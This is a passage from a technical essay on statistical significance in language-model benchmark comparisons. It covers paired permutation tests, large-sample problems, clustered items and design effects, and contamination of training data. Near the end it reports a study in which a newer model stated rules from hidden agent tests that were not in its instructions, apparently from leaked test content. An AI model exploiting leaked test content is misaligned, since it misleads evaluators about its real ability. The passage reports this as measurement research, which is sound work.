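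Among the quantized models, the discordance rate alone was a poor guide to whether accuracy had fallen. The 8B model in 8-bit floating point lost 1,095 items and gained 1,106, so its accuracy barely changed. With 8-bit attention, it had almost the same discordance rate but lost 1,241 items and gained 1,042, so its accuracy fell. A rule of thumb from earlier work that treats accuracy drops of up to two points as negligible would have missed that decline and every other small one in the table.

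The 70B model's 0.29-point drop is closer to the limit of what the test can detect. It lost 453 items and gained 395, so $z$ is 1.99. A two-sided exact test would have given a p-value of 0.0502, just above the usual threshold. If the same gap and discordance rate held on 50,000 items, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.002.

Kübler and colleagues also used two tests that combine the six benchmarks differently. One uses the most significant drop on any single benchmark, correcting for the choice of the worst of six, and the other combines the six separate p-values. They count a model as degraded if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. That rule could raise the false-positive rate to as much as 15%, although the rate stayed lower in most simulations.

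By this rule, the 8B model with 8-bit weights also counts as degraded, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.013 on the two additional tests, although its overall drop was only 0.11 points. The evidence came mostly from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, where the model lost 17 items and gained four. This result depends on 21 disagreements in one of many comparisons, so it deserves a repeat on new questions before anyone relies on it.

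The scoring method can also change the p-value. In another experiment, the researchers tested two quantized 8B models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored each answer by how closely its wording matched reference answers. One model's average fell from 59.2% to 58.2%, and the permutation test on these graded scores gave a p-value of 0.0014. When the researchers converted each score to right or wrong at a cut-off of 50%, the p-value rose to 0.047, because the conversion discards most of the information about how much each answer changed.

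Detecting a drop of 0.3 points is a success if the question is whether anything changed. Engineers who write faster software for running a model often intend to leave its accuracy unchanged. Zero is then the right value to test against, so nobody has to decide how large a drop would matter, and even a small decline is evidence of a bug or lost precision.

### The large-sample problem since the 1930s

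Statisticians discussed this behaviour long before AI benchmarks existed. *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem* (Spanos, 2023) traces the history back to Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1935 that a larger experiment is more sensitive and can detect "quantitatively smaller departures from the null hypothesis". In 1938, Joseph Berkson described the same fact as a defect. He argued that with around 200,000 observations, the p-value of a chi-square test would be below any usual limit of significance, and that if researchers know the result in advance, "it is no test at all".

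In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), the psychologist Paul Meehl developed this into an argument about scientific theories. He observed that better measurements make a theory in physics harder to confirm, because the theory predicts a number and greater precision narrows the range of results that count as agreement. A typical psychological theory predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Greater precision makes this prediction easier to confirm, because almost any two groups differ a little. As precision increases, even a worthless theory's chance of producing a significant result in the predicted direction approaches one half.

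Meehl's argument depends on the claim that exact equality almost never occurs. Two groups could have the same average only if every influence on the outcome were equal, or if all the differences cancelled. In Meehl's example, a father's religion is linked to how quickly his child names colours, because religion correlates with social class, and class correlates with vocabulary and with willingness to please a teacher. Meehl and David Lykken examined 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, club membership and interest in woodworking, in data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors. They found statistically significant relationships in 91% of the pairs of variables.

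The same argument applies to benchmarks. Two separately trained models differ in their data, size and training methods, and there is no reason for the effects on average accuracy to cancel exactly. A true gap of zero is plausible in only a few cases, such as two runs of the same model. For most other pairs, a developer who predicts that a new method will raise the score has about an even chance of being proved right on a large enough benchmark, whatever the merits of the method. If the developer instead predicted the size of the improvement, adding items would make the test more demanding, as in physics.

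Very large samples were common by the 2010s. *Too Big to Fail*, a 2013 commentary by Lin, Lucas and Shmueli, responded to internet datasets that often had well over 10,000 observations. Its main example used more than 300,000 camera sales on eBay. Spanos gives a more extreme case from a 2022 economics study by Abouk and colleagues. In a table of 42 comparisons between averages, 40 had p-values that rounded to zero. In one of the other two, both averages were reported as 2.51, yet the p-value was 0.0056.

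If the test's assumptions hold, such results are correct detections of differences too small to show up in the table, although Spanos calls them "spurious". Spanos also notes that violated assumptions, a separate problem, can raise the true false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test to around 97%. A larger sample does not correct this.

Shalizi replies to this complaint that the test is working as intended and the mistake is treating significance as importance. "Statistically detectable" might have been a better term than "statistically significant". Shalizi recommends always reporting a confidence interval with the p-value.

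Two comparisons can have the same p-value but call for different decisions. On 1,000 items, model A wins 68 of 100 disagreements and leads by 3.6 points. On 50,000 items, it wins 2,625 of 5,000 disagreements and leads by 0.5 points. The exact p-value is 0.0004 in both cases, but the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 1.7 to 5.5 points in the first and from 0.2 to 0.8 in the second. An evaluator who would switch to A for a gain of at least one point should switch in the first case but not in the second.

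This reply seems right about the test, but it doesn't answer Berkson's practical complaint. If two models almost certainly differ and the benchmark is very large, an evaluator learns little from a significant result except which model is ahead.

### Do stricter thresholds help?

Evaluators most often demand a smaller p-value because they make many comparisons, but the half-point gap on 50,000 items easily passes a threshold corrected for this. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce about two significant pairs on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 45 must reach a p-value of about 0.001, or a $z$ of 3.26. The half-point gap would still pass after correction for all 105 pairs among 15 models.

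Leaderboards also grow over time. If an evaluator keeps adding items and checking the p-value, and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05, the false-positive rate can rise far above 5%. An anytime-valid test keeps the rate at or below 5% however often the evaluator checks. In the version Kotawala uses, an imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on which model will win each disagreement, spreading the stake over 98 guesses about how often A wins. If the models are equally good, the chance that the bettor ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20, so reaching 20 counts as significant at the 5% level.

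In simulations based on real leaderboard pairs, this test had false-positive rates of 3.5% and 4.3%, and it needed about twice as many items as an ordinary test to detect real gaps. In the half-point example, the bettor would have about nine units after 50,000 items, short of the 20 needed. If the gap and discordance rate stayed the same, the total would pass 20 at about 57,000 items.

Other proposals lower the significance threshold as the sample grows. According to Spanos, Erich Lehmann suggested this in 1958, and some textbooks now advise it. One scale that Spanos prints starts at 0.05 for 100 observations and falls to 0.0001 for 10,000 and 10⁻⁸ for 200,000. The half-point gap has a p-value of about 10⁻¹² on 200,000 items, which is below even that threshold. In 1982, I. J. Good proposed multiplying the p-value by $\sqrt{n/100}$, up to a maximum of 0.5, to make results from different sample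 sizes comparable. For the half-point gap on 50,000 items, the adjusted p-value is 0.009, which is still below 0.05.

Bayesian methods lead to a stricter rule of this kind. They compare how well two hypotheses predict the data: that the gap is zero, and that it could take any of a range of plausible values. If the second hypothesis carries about as much prior information as a single item, the ratio in favour of zero is approximately

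$$\sqrt{n}\,e^{-z^2/2}$$

The data favour a real gap when this ratio is below 1, which happens when $z^2 > \ln n$. With 50,000 items, $z$ must exceed 3.29.

This rule and a p-value can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose $z$ is 2.5 on 50,000 items. The p-value is 0.012, which most evaluators would call significant, but the ratio is about 10 to 1 in favour of a zero gap. Dennis Lindley described this conflict in 1957, and statisticians now call it the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The half-point gap has a $z$ of 3.54, so it also passes the Bayesian rule, but the ratio is only about 2.3 to 1 in favour of a nonzero gap.

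The next table compares the rules at 10% discordance.

| Rule | $z$ needed at 50,000 items | Items at which a 0.5-point gap passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% threshold | 1.96 | 15,400 |
| Good's adjusted p-value below 0.05 | 3.06 | 36,000 |
| Bonferroni, 45 comparisons | 3.26 | 42,500 |
| Bayesian, $z^2 > \ln n$ | 3.29 | 42,600 |
| Anytime-valid betting test | 3.75 | 57,000 |

Each rule only delays the result, because $z$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ while the required value grows much more slowly or not at all. Spanos likewise concludes that adjusting the threshold to the sample size can ease the problem but not solve it.

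To keep a trivial gap insignificant however many items are added, the required $z$ would have to grow as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. Requiring $z$ to exceed $c\sqrt{n}$, for some constant $c$, is the same as requiring the gap to exceed $c\sqrt{d}$. This is a minimum gap that does not depend on the number of items but varies with how often the models disagree. An evaluator would do better to choose the minimum gap directly.

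Corrections for multiple comparisons and repeated checks are still worth making because they prevent false detections that would otherwise become common. On small benchmarks, however, the stricter threshold also causes tests to miss score differences that matter.

### Benchmarks with too few items

Many published comparisons have the opposite problem. Kotawala compared every pair of five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, for a total of 40 comparisons. In 11 of them, the benchmark was too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. These were all seven comparisons with gaps of two points or less and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points. The benchmarks were large enough to reliably detect every gap above five points. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were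 too small to detect reliably, even with 12,032 items.

Kotawala's measure is the resolution ratio, $q = n/n^*$. Here $n^*$ is the number of items that would give a test 80% power at the 5% threshold if the true gap equalled the observed one:

$$n^* \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{g^2}$$

The 1.96 is the significance threshold, and the 0.84 is the additional distance needed for 80% of samples to exceed it. A comparison is "resolved" if $q$ is at least 1.

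The comparison of Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, where the p-value was close to 0.05, has a $q$ of about one half. Resolving the 0.46-point gap would take 20,255 items, and the benchmark has 10,042. If 0.46 points were the true gap, a new set of 10,042 items would give a significant result only about half the time. A borderline p-value is therefore weak evidence that a repeat would also be significant, even if the gap is real.

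Corrections for multiple comparisons raise the number of unresolved pairs on the first leaderboard from 11 to 14. On MMLU-Pro, these corrections leave the count at four, but anytime-valid testing raises it to five, and accounting for related questions within subjects raises it to six.

When $q$ is calculated from the observed gap, it describes a comparison that has already taken place. The formula is more useful for planning, when the evaluator enters a gap chosen in advance. Kotawala checked the formula by resampling three real pairs with gaps between 6 and 10 points. With the prescribed number of items, the tests detected the gap in 80% to 83% of trials. With 20% fewer items, they detected it in around 70%.

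The number of items needed to detect a 0.2-point drop with 95% probability depends heavily on the discordance rate, which is why Kübler and colleagues say there is no general answer. For a one-sided 5% test, the formula gives about 54,000 items at 2% discordance and 271,000 at 10%.

Common statistical calculators can also mislead evaluators about how many items they need. Many are designed for comparing two separate samples, so evaluators may try to adjust the result by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two models' scores. Kotawala found that with three popular tools or formulas, this gives only half the required number, because their result accounts for the variance of one model's score, while the gap depends on the variance of both. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this method gives 515 items when the correct number is 1,028.

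Chandrahas's comparison of nine models on MMLU shows how much statistical significance can depend on the method. The three non-significant gaps between neighbouring models were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each with a corrected p-value of 0.065. The 0.8-point gap, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had a p-value of about 0.03 before correction. If those two models disagreed on 10% of the questions, a paired test would have given a $z$ of 3.0, compared with 2.2 for the unpaired test. Chandrahas therefore describes three as an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps.

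Whether a benchmark is too sensitive or not sensitive enough depends on the pair of models. At 12,032 items and 20% discordance, an observed gap must reach 0.8 points to be significant, so trivial gaps between unrelated models usually go undetected. For a model and its compressed copy with 2% discordance, a gap of 0.25 points is enough at the same number of items.

A high resolution ratio does not mean that a gap is worth caring about. Dividing $n$ by $n^*$ gives

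$$q \approx \left(\frac{z}{2.80}\right)^2$$

Requiring $q$ to be at least 1 is therefore the same as requiring a p-value of about 0.005 or less. The 0.86-point gap between ultiima and Qwen2.5, with a p-value of 0.008, is significant but unresolved. Kotawala acknowledges that $q$ contains no more information about a single pair than the p-value does. For a fixed gap, $q$ rises in proportion to the number of items. For the half-point gap, $q$ is 0.3 on 10,000 items, 1.6 on 50,000 and 3.2 on 100,000.

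## When items are related: choosing what to shuffle

The calculations so far treat every item as a separate draw from the item population. Developers often break this assumption to make a benchmark larger, by asking several questions about one passage, translating one problem into many languages, or filling a template with different names and numbers. Each resulting group of related items is a cluster. For example, a model that misreads a passage tends to fail several of the questions about it.

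De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions on industrial maintenance from only 118 rules written by engineers. A program split each rule into the combinations of sensor readings that could trigger it, then paired these with different answer options. They estimate an effective sample size of about 130, close to the number of rules. The three best models scored within one point of each other, and rule-level tests could not separate them.

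### Why flipping single items understates the variance

Pairing removes any difficulty that the two models share, so clustering matters only if the paired differences within a cluster are correlated. For example, if only model B misreads a passage, model A gets several questions right that B gets wrong, and the opposite may happen on the next passage.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the correlation between the paired differences of two items from the same cluster. Suppose that a cluster has $m$ items and that a single paired difference has variance $\sigma^2$. Each of the $m$ items adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance of their sum, and each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different items adds $\text{ICC}\times\sigma^2$. The total is

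$$m\sigma^2\,[\,1 + (m-1)\times\text{ICC}\,]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the effective number of items, which is how many independent items would measure the gap equally well. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the same short proof for repeated answers from one model.

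As with the duplicated question earlier, flipping each item separately removes the related pairs' contribution to the variance, because the product of two items' score differences averages zero across the shuffles. The shuffled sum therefore has a variance of only $m\sigma^2$, which is too small by a factor equal to the design effect. The ordinary t-test and McNemar's test have the same fault. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (2021) likewise concludes that a sign test that assumes the wrong cluster structure rejects a true null hypothesis too often.

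### Fifty clusters and no true gap

Suppose a benchmark takes its questions from 50 textbooks, and two models are equally good across the whole population of textbooks. If the ICC of the paired differences is only 0.01 and discordance is 10%, A's lead varies between textbooks with a standard deviation of about three points. The table shows what happens when an evaluator flips single items and uses a 5% threshold.

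| Items | Items per textbook | Design effect | Effective items | Item-level standard error | True standard error | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.19 | 840 | 1.00 points | 1.09 points | 7% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.99 | 3,340 | 0.32 points | 0.55 points | 26% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 10.99 | 4,550 | 0.14 points | 0.47 points | 55% |

Adding more questions from the same 50 textbooks pushes the false-positive rate toward 100%, whereas adding independent items would not raise it. The item-level standard error keeps shrinking as questions are added, but the true standard error never falls below 0.45 points, because questions from these textbooks can never provide more information than 50/0.01, or 5,000, independent items.

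With these clusters, the half-point gap on 50,000 items has a p-value of about 0.29, up from 0.0004 when the items were independent. A stricter threshold such as 0.001 would still give a false-positive rate of about 32%.

The false-positive rate depends on how the benchmark grows. If its developers add new textbooks and keep 20 questions from each, the design effect stays at 1.19 and the false-positive rate at 7%, however many items there are. A 10,000-item benchmark with 20 questions from each of 500 textbooks provides as much information as about 8,400 independent items, compared with 3,340 for one with 200 questions from each of 50 textbooks.

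### Design effects on real benchmarks

Miller used scores from Anthropic's models to compare ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within clusters. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
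|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points | 1.10 |

The design effect is the square of the ratio, so DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. These figures are for a single model's score and do not apply directly to the gap between two models. For the gap, the evaluator has to calculate the clustered standard error from the paired differences.

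Templates can produce even stronger clustering. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) ran a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of each grade-school word problem by changing its details. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.24 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The ICC was about 0.74, so another version of the same problem added little information. The ordinary 95% intervals had almost the same width in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

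On SWE-bench Verified, where the clusters are 12 software repositories, Qiu found a much lower median ICC of 0.034 across 129 submitted systems. These are also single-system results. Much of the correlation arose because some repositories have harder tasks, and adjusting for difficulty reduced the median ICC to 0.012.

Repeated answers to one question form a cluster too. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same responses ten times each. Treating the ten verdicts as independent understated the standard error by a median factor of 2.7. Even for the model with the least correlated verdicts, ten provided only as much information as about 1.8 independent ones, and more repeats could not have raised that above two. An evaluator who collects several answers per question should average them into one score before calculating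 the paired difference, as Miller recommends.

### The gap between models on MMLU-Pro

Kotawala measured clustering in the paired differences themselves on MMLU-Pro, treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters, with an average of 859 questions each. The analysis covers the nine pairs of neighbours among the top ten models. The median ICC is only 0.001, but because the clusters are so large, the median design effect is 1.88. The table below shows results for four of the nine pairs. Its last column uses Kotawala's design effects and a t-distribution with 13 degrees of freedom, which allows for the small number of subjects.

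| Ranks | Gap in points | Design effect | p-value, independent items | p-value, clustered by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 31.5 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.02 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 6.7 | 0.00006 | 0.14 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.000007 | 0.0006 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 1.9 | 0.008 | 0.07 |

The largest gap in the table has weaker evidence behind it than a gap one-seventh its size. The design effect is largest for the models ranked fourth and fifth, because the gap between them varies greatly by subject. The seventh and eighth models differ by about the same amount in every subject, so clustering has no measurable effect and their 0.91-point gap remains significant.

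This correction raises the number of unresolved pairs from four to six. The count is fairly stable. When Kotawala redrew the 14 subjects at random 1,000 times, five or six pairs were unresolved in all but one of the redraws. Leaving out one subject at a time also gave five or six.

The choice of clusters matters more. Splitting each subject in half leaves five pairs unresolved, while grouping questions into four difficulty levels leaves all nine unresolved. With 14 random groups, the count returns to four, as expected when the groups are unrelated to the answers.

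Accounting for clustering does not always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked four models using 1,200 comparisons between research proposals. The comparisons came in groups of six that shared background literature, making 200 groups. Resampling whole groups widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

### How to flip whole clusters

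The repair is to shuffle clusters as units:

1. Assign each item to a cluster, using information about how the developers made the benchmark.
2. Calculate the paired difference on each item and add up the differences within each cluster. With right/wrong scoring, this sum is A's lead in that cluster.
3. Toss one coin for each cluster. On heads, flip the sign of the cluster's sum.
4. Add up the resulting sums and divide by the total number of items to get a shuffled gap.
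5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and calculate the p-value in the same way as for single items.

Suppose that a reading test has eight passages. The models disagree on 28 questions, and within each passage the same model wins every disagreement:

| Passage | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
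| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

A wins 22 of the 28 disagreements and B wins six, so A leads by 16. If each disagreement gets its own coin toss, the probability of a lead at least this large in either direction is 0.004. If each passage gets one toss, there are only 256 possible sign patterns, and 54 of them produce a lead of at least 16 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.21.

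The p-values differ because the shuffled leads have different variances. The variance is 28 when the evaluator flips single items, since each disagreement contributes 1. It rises to 134, the sum of the squared passage leads, when the evaluator flips passages. The ratio of the second variance to the first, 4.8, is an estimate of the design effect.

The false-positive rate is exact only if the clusters are independent and, under the null hypothesis, each cluster's summed score difference is as likely to take any value as its negative. Right/wrong scores meet this symmetry condition for single items whenever the models have equal accuracy, but cluster sums may not. If A loses narrowly on most passages and wins heavily on a few, the false-positive rate with ten passages can be as far off as it was with the ten lopsided graded scores earlier.

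With many clusters, approximate validity is enough. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) gives a further condition for large samples: no cluster can dominate. The sum of the squared cluster sizes, divided by the square of the total number of items, must approach zero as clusters are added. For clusters of equal size, this ratio is one over the number of clusters, so 50 equally sized textbooks give 0.02. If one textbook supplied half of all the questions, the ratio would be at least 0.25, however many other textbooks there were.

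Evaluators should check which units their software shuffles. Chandrahas's library can resample whole clusters when it calculates a confidence interval, but its paired permutation test flips single items. A user could therefore get an interval that accounts for clustering and a p-value that doesn't.

### What to do with few clusters

With $K$ clusters there are $2^K$ sign patterns, and the most extreme lead occurs in at least two of them, once in each direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

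$$\frac{2}{2^K} = 2^{1-K}$$

With five clusters, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the test cannot reach 0.05 even if A wins every cluster by a wide margin and the benchmark has 50,000 items. With six clusters the minimum is 0.031, and A must lead in all six to reach it. Passing a Bonferroni threshold for 45 comparisons takes at least 11 clusters. Adding shuffles or questions within the same clusters does not change these limits.

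Clustered standard errors have no such lower limit on the p-value. If $S_c$ is the sum of the paired differences in cluster $c$, $m_c$ is the number of items in it and $g$ is the overall gap, Miller's formula for a paired comparison simplifies to

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (S_c - m_c\,g)^2}$$

When the gap is small, this standard error is close to the standard deviation of the gaps from cluster flips, so the two methods give similar p-values if there are many clusters. With few clusters, the formula tends to give standard errors that are too small. In *GYROval*, a study of cultural values in language models, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a common rule of thumb that the formula needs about 50 clusters. They put the false-positive rate of nominal 5% tests at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters.

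Qiu's experiments on single-model scores show the same weakness in the cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole clusters instead of single items. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 GSM-Symbolic templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. The ten templates were split across three difficulty levels, which left only three or four to redraw at each level. On SWE-bench, coverage was 91% with eight repositories and 53% with two. It was zero with one repository, because every redraw returned the same tasks.

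Qiu estimates the ICC from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. On tests with few templates or repositories, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. But coverage with ten templates was only 76% for pass@16, which measures whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. For a comparison of two models, the ICC would have to come from paired differences, and Kotawala's results suggest that this ICC can vary greatly between pairs of models.

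Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2017) studied sign flips for data with a few large clusters. In their method, described by Ritzwoller and colleagues, the evaluator estimates the effect separately in each cluster and flips the signs of these estimates. As a cluster grows, the central limit theorem makes its estimate approximately normal, and therefore symmetric. The false-positive rate then approaches 5% even if the number of clusters stays fixed and their variances differ.

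However, this result assumes that the true effect is the same in every cluster. For a benchmark, the null hypothesis would then be a zero gap in every subject, which rules out one model's advantage in algebra offsetting the other's in law. If the gaps vary between subjects, adding questions to each subject does not make the gaps symmetric. The evaluator has to assume that the subjects are a random sample from a population in which the gaps are distributed roughly symmetrically around zero.

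A simpler alternative, proposed by Ibragimov and Müller in 2010, is a t-test on the cluster estimates, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. Under the same assumptions as for the sign flips, it keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% in the limit of large clusters, even with two clusters. The rate can fall far below 5% when the clusters have unequal variances, and Canay and colleagues found that sign flips had considerably more power in their simulations. With five clusters, though, only the t-test can give a significant result.

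### Are the subjects a sample?

The analysis of MMLU-Pro treats its 14 subjects as draws from a larger population of subjects. Economists have argued over such assumptions, because researchers can group the same data in many ways. Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller's 2015 survey of clustering describes a consensus in favour of larger clusters, until there are too few. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, reply that unnecessarily large clusters do harm and that correlation within groups is not enough to justify a correction. A sample needs a correction if the population contains clusters that are missing from the sample. Experiments also need one if researchers assign treatments to whole clusters, but this doesn't apply to a benchmark where both models answer every item.

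They illustrate this with a simulated population of ten million people in 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the rest, so the average effect was zero. They drew 10,000 random samples of about 1% of the population, each of which included all 100 clusters. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95.0% of the time. Clustered standard errors were about seven times larger, and the intervals based on them always contained the true effect. If the 100 clusters had instead been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered standard errors would have been correct and the ordinary ones wrong. Researchers cannot tell from the sample alone which situation applies.

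Qiu found a similar contrast on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. In one experiment, each draw used all the problems from 12 of the combinations, so the mix changed every time. Ordinary intervals covered the true score only 58% of the time, and a correction based on the ICC raised this to 95%. In another experiment, every draw had the same mix, and ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time.

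The answer also determines how to interpret a significant result. In the 50-textbook example, the models are equal across all textbooks but usually differ by a fraction of a point on any particular 50. A significant result is a false detection if the claim is about textbooks in general, but it reflects a real but trivial gap if the claim is about questions from those 50 books.

For MMLU-Pro, the item-level test is appropriate for a claim about more questions with the same mix of 14 subjects, and it gives a p-value of 0.00006 for the 1.88-point gap between the fifth and sixth models. For a claim that one model has better general knowledge, including in subjects the benchmark leaves out, the subject-level p-value of 0.14 is the better guide, although nobody chose the 14 subjects at random. It is easier to decide whether to treat passages, templates and source documents as a sample. Hardly anyone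 wants to know which model is better at questions about 588 particular passages, so evaluators should treat the passages as a sample.

The same choice arises when several benchmarks are pooled. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) compares methods for deciding when a model should reason at length, using 23,061 items from 15 benchmarks. For one comparison involving chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning, resampling the items gives a p-value of 0.001, while flipping the signs of the 15 benchmark differences gives 0.13. The paper reports both because they test different things. Only the second test gives every benchmark equal weight.

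### How to find hidden clusters

Benchmark files often omit the information an evaluator needs to define clusters. The best place to start is how the developers produced the items. Useful labels include the source document, the template, the original version of a translated question, and the software repository.

Grouping items by a single label, such as source document, may miss some of the links between them. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) traced 406 questions on Indian financial regulation to 34 documents. Some questions asked about contradictions between two documents, and merging the documents connected in this way left 27 clusters. Repeating all 66 pairwise model comparisons with these clusters reduced the number of significant pairs from 36 to 29, with eight pairs losing significance and one gaining it.

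GSM-Symbolic's templates are also related to one another, because all 250 come from only 100 original questions, each with versions at two or three difficulty levels. Qiu first split the templates at random within each level, intending to estimate the ICC on one part and check it on the other. In every split, at least 28 original questions had templates in both parts, so Qiu repeated the analysis with each original question's templates kept together. For a permutation test, it would likewise be safer to use the original question as the cluster, rather than the template.

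Items can also be related without a common source. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found that models' performance was correlated across prompts in major benchmarks, and that accounting for this could change the models' rankings. Similarity in meaning between prompts explained part of the correlation, as did failures shared by many models. An evaluator can therefore use text-similarity software to group near-duplicates before running the test.

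Once there is a candidate grouping, the scores can show how much it matters. The evaluator estimates the design effect of the paired differences, then repeats the calculation with random groups of the same sizes. If the items are independent, the estimates vary around 1 with a standard deviation of approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}$$

With 14 clusters this is about 0.4. The design effects of 1.2 and 1.4 that Kotawala found for two of the MMLU-Pro pairs could therefore be due to chance, but those of 6.7 and 31.5 could not. The design effect is a better guide than the ICC, because with hundreds of items per cluster even an ICC of 0.001 can matter.

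Groups based on the models' own answers are misleading in this check. The difficulty levels that left all nine MMLU-Pro pairs unresolved came from the average accuracy of the same ten models. Two models can rarely disagree on questions that almost every model gets right, so most disagreements, and most of the leading model's advantage, fall in the harder groups. The ICC is then high even if the questions share nothing but their difficulty. The four levels also cover the whole range of difficulty, so there are no unseen levels to correct for.

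Some clusters leave no trace in the benchmark itself, such as a set of exam questions that leaked into only one model's training data.

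## Contaminated and shared training data

A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data contains its items or close copies of them. The model can answer those items from memory, so its score may overstate how well it would do on new questions. When two models are compared, a leak to only one of them creates a score gap, while an equal leak to both shrinks any existing gap. Leaked items also tend to come in blocks, such as one exam paper or one web page, which makes the items in a block depend on each other.

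### When only one model saw the items

Suppose that models A and B would each answer 60% of new questions correctly, but 3% of the benchmark's items leaked into A's training data. If A gets 90% of the leaked items right, it leads by 0.9 points (3% of 30) despite having equal ability. If exactly one model is right on 10% of items, this gap becomes significant at about 4,700 items. Adding items while the leaked share stays at 3% makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. On 50,000 items, the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 1.2 points.

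The permutation test correctly detects that model A scores higher on this benchmark, and A would score higher again if the evaluation were repeated. Memorised and reasoned answers earn the same point, so shuffling the scores cannot distinguish them. If the evaluator is making a claim about new questions, the result is a false detection.

Larger benchmarks are more sensitive to such leaks. The table shows how many items must leak to A alone for the gap to just reach significance, assuming 10% discordance and, as before, a 30-point rise in A's accuracy on the leaked items.

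| Items | Gap needed | Leaked items needed | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.96 points | 65 | 6.5% |
| 12,032 | 0.57 points | 227 | 1.9% |
| 50,000 | 0.28 points | 462 | 0.9% |

A leak can also reverse a real difference. If B is better than A by 0.5 points on new questions, the 3% leak puts A ahead by 0.4, and this lead becomes significant at about 24,000 items.

Test questions do leak to some models more than others. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four public base models, which lack the later training that turns models into assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and a benchmark question, let it keep writing after its answer, and searched the output for other items from the same test set. They counted an item as leaked only if the complete question, any options and the correct answer all appeared. By this rule, 96%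 of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had leaked to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and 9% to DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. On MMLU, the shares were 6.9% and less than 0.1%. With MMLU's 14,042 questions and 10% discordance, a leak of 6.9% to only one of two models produces a significant lead if it raises that model's accuracy on the leaked questions by eight points.

Two versions of one model can differ in the same way. Qin and colleagues also ran Kimi-K3.1-Pro and the earlier Kimi-K3 on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which scores agents with tests they cannot see. An automatic judge found that the newer model stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions on nine tasks, while the older model did so on one.

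### When both models saw the same items

Many developers train on overlapping collections of web pages, so two models being compared may have been trained on the same benchmark questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a public training corpus built from web crawls, for benchmark questions. It classified 27.7% of MMLU questions, 16.2% of MMLU-Pro questions and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge questions as contaminated.

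If both models answer the leaked items correctly, those items become ties. Swapping the models' labels on a tie changes nothing, so two equally good models remain exchangeable and the false-positive rate stays at 5%. The same holds if both models memorise imperfectly, provided each is equally likely to have learned any given answer.

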